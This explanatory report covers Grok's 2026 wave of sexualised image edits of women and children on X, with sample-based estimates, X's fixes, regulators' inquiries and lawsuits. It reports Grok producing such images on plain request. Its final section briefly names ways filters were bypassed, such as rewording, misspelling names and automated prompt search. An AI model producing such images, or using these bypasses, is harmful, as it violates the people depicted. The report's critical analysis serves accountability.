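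On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. Many users were asking it to undress women and children or put them in sexual positions.

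*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that a post from Grok's account acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent repairs, though a chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its developer knows. In a statement quoted by TechSpot, an X spokesperson put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

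### Counting the images

The figure that regulators and courts cite most comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool helped to classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts: 12,995 sexualised images, and 101 sexualised images that probably showed children. CCDH scaled these up to the whole:

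12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

Sampling error could move the first figure by only about 1%. The second is based on just 101 pictures, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. That range doesn't include any errors in classification or in judging age.

In its count of sexualized images, CCDH included photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, or with sexual fluids, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It didn't look at the prompts, so the total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who don't exist. It also didn't determine how many of the pictures were illegal. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, therefore goes too far in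 writing that Grok made at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. That number is a central estimate, not a minimum, and it counts pictures that appeared to show children and met a broad definition of "sexualised".

Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier study of X. A court dismissed the suit, and his appeal was pending in January 2026. CCDH is therefore an opponent of the company, but the Times reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Its reporters used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images from the first week of January, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women. This estimate is lower than CCDH's partly because it leaves out men and children. The researcher Genevieve Oh estimated the sexualised share at 85%.

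The exact total is uncertain, but even the lowest estimate is very large. For comparison, the Times reports that one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. All three estimates cover only Grok's output on X, so they exclude anything people made privately in Grok's app and on its website.

### What X changed

On 8 January X restricted image creation to paying users. This cut the number of images sharply, but paying users could still request the same edits. On 14 January X said it had added technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

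The announcement is among the best evidence on the state of the safeguards, because X wouldn't have needed to add a block on such edits two weeks into the wave if the account had already had an effective one. Most users also didn't need to hide what they wanted, since they asked in public replies.

The new rule was also narrow. The Times found that the account now ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restriction didn't cover Grok's separate app or website, where users could still make sexual content in private. Musk wrote on the same day that Grok, with its adult setting on, was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". Enforcing that distinction requires knowing whether the person in a picture is real, which the picture alone may not show.

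Removing existing images was also slow. On 15 January, 29% of the sampled sexualised images of children were still accessible on X. Engadget reported that images could still be opened at their direct URLs after X removed the posts. WIRED found in June 2026 that sexualised images from Grok persisted.

### Regulators

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January. Countries including France, India, Australia and Brazil started inquiries. California's attorney general opened one on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. Canada's privacy commissioner widened an existing investigation of X to cover the images and opened another into xAI.

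Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and protect users from it. On 3 February it concluded that it had no jurisdiction over xAI in this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Ofcom could therefore examine Grok on X but not the separate Grok app, which X's January restriction had not covered either.

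Ofcom then tested X and Grok in February and March using accounts it controlled. On 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content and the related duties on complaints and reporting. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator had found that some accounts that hadn't proved their age could view age-restricted pornography, and X fixed this at once. That fault was not directly connected to the reports about Grok. By mid-October Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding on the illegal images. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

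The European Commission opened its own investigation of Grok's deployment on X in late January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had a duty to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December 2026.

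Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If that is accurate, it makes an oversight more plausible, but it doesn't show who decided what the filters should allow. French prosecutors, by contrast, suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report from March that Vergnolle cites.

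In Ireland, where X has its European headquarters, the Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in February into whether X had handled Europeans' personal data lawfully when Grok altered their pictures. The commission does not have to decide whether a particular picture is obscene, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data either way.

Lawmakers have started to regulate the tools themselves. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which produce fake nudes of real people, took effect in the first week of December 2026. Minnesota's ban began on 1 August, with fines of up to $500,000. xAI tried to block it and failed (TechSpot, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, 2026). Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs a new prohibition when it hasn't enforced existing duties. Her doubt is reasonable for Grok on X, which existing law may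 cover. But the British case suggests that a law aimed at platforms can miss a generator's separate app, which a rule about tools would reach.

### Lawsuits

Private plaintiffs and cities sued before the states did. Three teenagers in Tennessee sued over sexual images, alleging that abusers used one teenager's school yearbook and homecoming photographs, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. Baltimore sued X, xAI and SpaceX in March under its consumer protection ordinance. The city claims that xAI promoted Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people, according to GigaLaw's *Baltimore Sues xAI, Alleges Grok Chatbot Violates Consumer Protection Law*.

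A proposed class action in California alleges that xAI trains Grok on the model's own abusive output (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). No court has ruled on that claim. If it were true, blocking requests would not be enough, because the company would be teaching the model to draw the prohibited content. In another California case, a federal judge allowed women suing over sexual deepfakes to remain anonymous, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable.

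In July xAI sued a user for the first time, alleging that a South Carolina man used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that xAI was at the same time defending itself against plaintiffs who argue that the company is responsible.

Virginia and Oregon filed separate suits on 23 November 2026 against SpaceX, X Corp. and the two companies that formerly used the xAI name. Both suits rely on ordinary consumer protection law, so the states don't need to prove that the companies made any illegal picture themselves. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) compares the claims.

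| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Main allegations | The companies misrepresented their safeguards and how well they enforced them, and concealed risks | The companies gave misleading assurances, failed to disclose known defects, and offered the tool without adequate safeguards |
| What the state wants, besides penalties | A court order, refunds for consumers and the return of gains | A permanent court order and the return of gains |
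| Highest penalty per wilful violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |

The total at stake depends on what a court counts as one violation, and Oregon wants it to count each misleading statement or omission separately.

Oregon alleges that Grok lacked protections the state calls standard in the industry: adequate adversarial testing before release, filters on prompts and outputs, independent evaluation, and monitoring of the methods people used to get around restrictions. Citing the complaint, Silverman (2026) also writes in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* that xAI and X Corp. together sent the CyberTipline, the US reporting service for suspected child exploitation, 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026.

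That 88% rise fits the state's account, but it doesn't measure Grok's output. X Corp.'s reports also cover material unrelated to Grok, and a company that looks harder will report more. Investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports that xAI had submitted since 2025, because the rest lacked information they needed.

The company replied, in a statement X's safety account also posted, that sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people have no place in Grok. It said the people responsible had broken its terms and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It also said that it had promptly tightened its protections, that classifiers screen every prompt and output, and that it suspends accounts and notifies the police.

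Some users may well have worked around a filter, particularly after the January changes. Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results shortly before the state filed its suit, which suggests that protections exist but don't always work. The reply fits the first two weeks much less well, because millions of sexualised images appeared in public before the company added the rule that would have stopped many of them. The reply also omits the date when the classifiers began to check every output, which could decide much of Oregon's case. Neither state's claims had reached a judgment by early December 2026.

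### How many cases needed a technical attack

Only the stolen-access case involved special software, and even then the thieves mainly needed customers' keys. The Bing and Designer users reworded their requests or misspelled a name. A plain request was enough for the bikini edits and most of the Grok wave. None of the public accounts describes automated prompt search, nonsense strings prepared on a surrogate model, or uploads with invisible changes.

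The study by Mustafa and colleagues of prompts that people disguise by hand is the laboratory work closest to the recorded misuse. Automated searches such as RISE address the harder problem of getting a prohibited result from a service whose filters work, and they may need more than a hundred requests for each success. Few people will go to that trouble when another popular service produces the result on the first request.

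Attack success rates also depend on what the tester counts as a failure. When a company tests its own system, a bikini edit of a stranger's photograph counts only if the company's policy forbids it and the graders notice that the person never agreed. A service could score well and still produce the pictures that caused the most public harm in these cases. The tests also don't measure the effect of how a product distributes its output. Grok's edits did more damage because the account published them under the victim's own post.

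X could have detected the wave of Grok images through account monitoring, without judging individual pictures. From the first days of January, it could see that image volume had jumped fourteenfold, with much of the increase coming in reply to photographs of women.

The public record probably understates technical attacks. Journalists and researchers could count Grok's images because its account posted them openly. A skilled attacker who gets a prohibited picture from a private session may leave traces only in the company's logs, which companies rarely publish. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.
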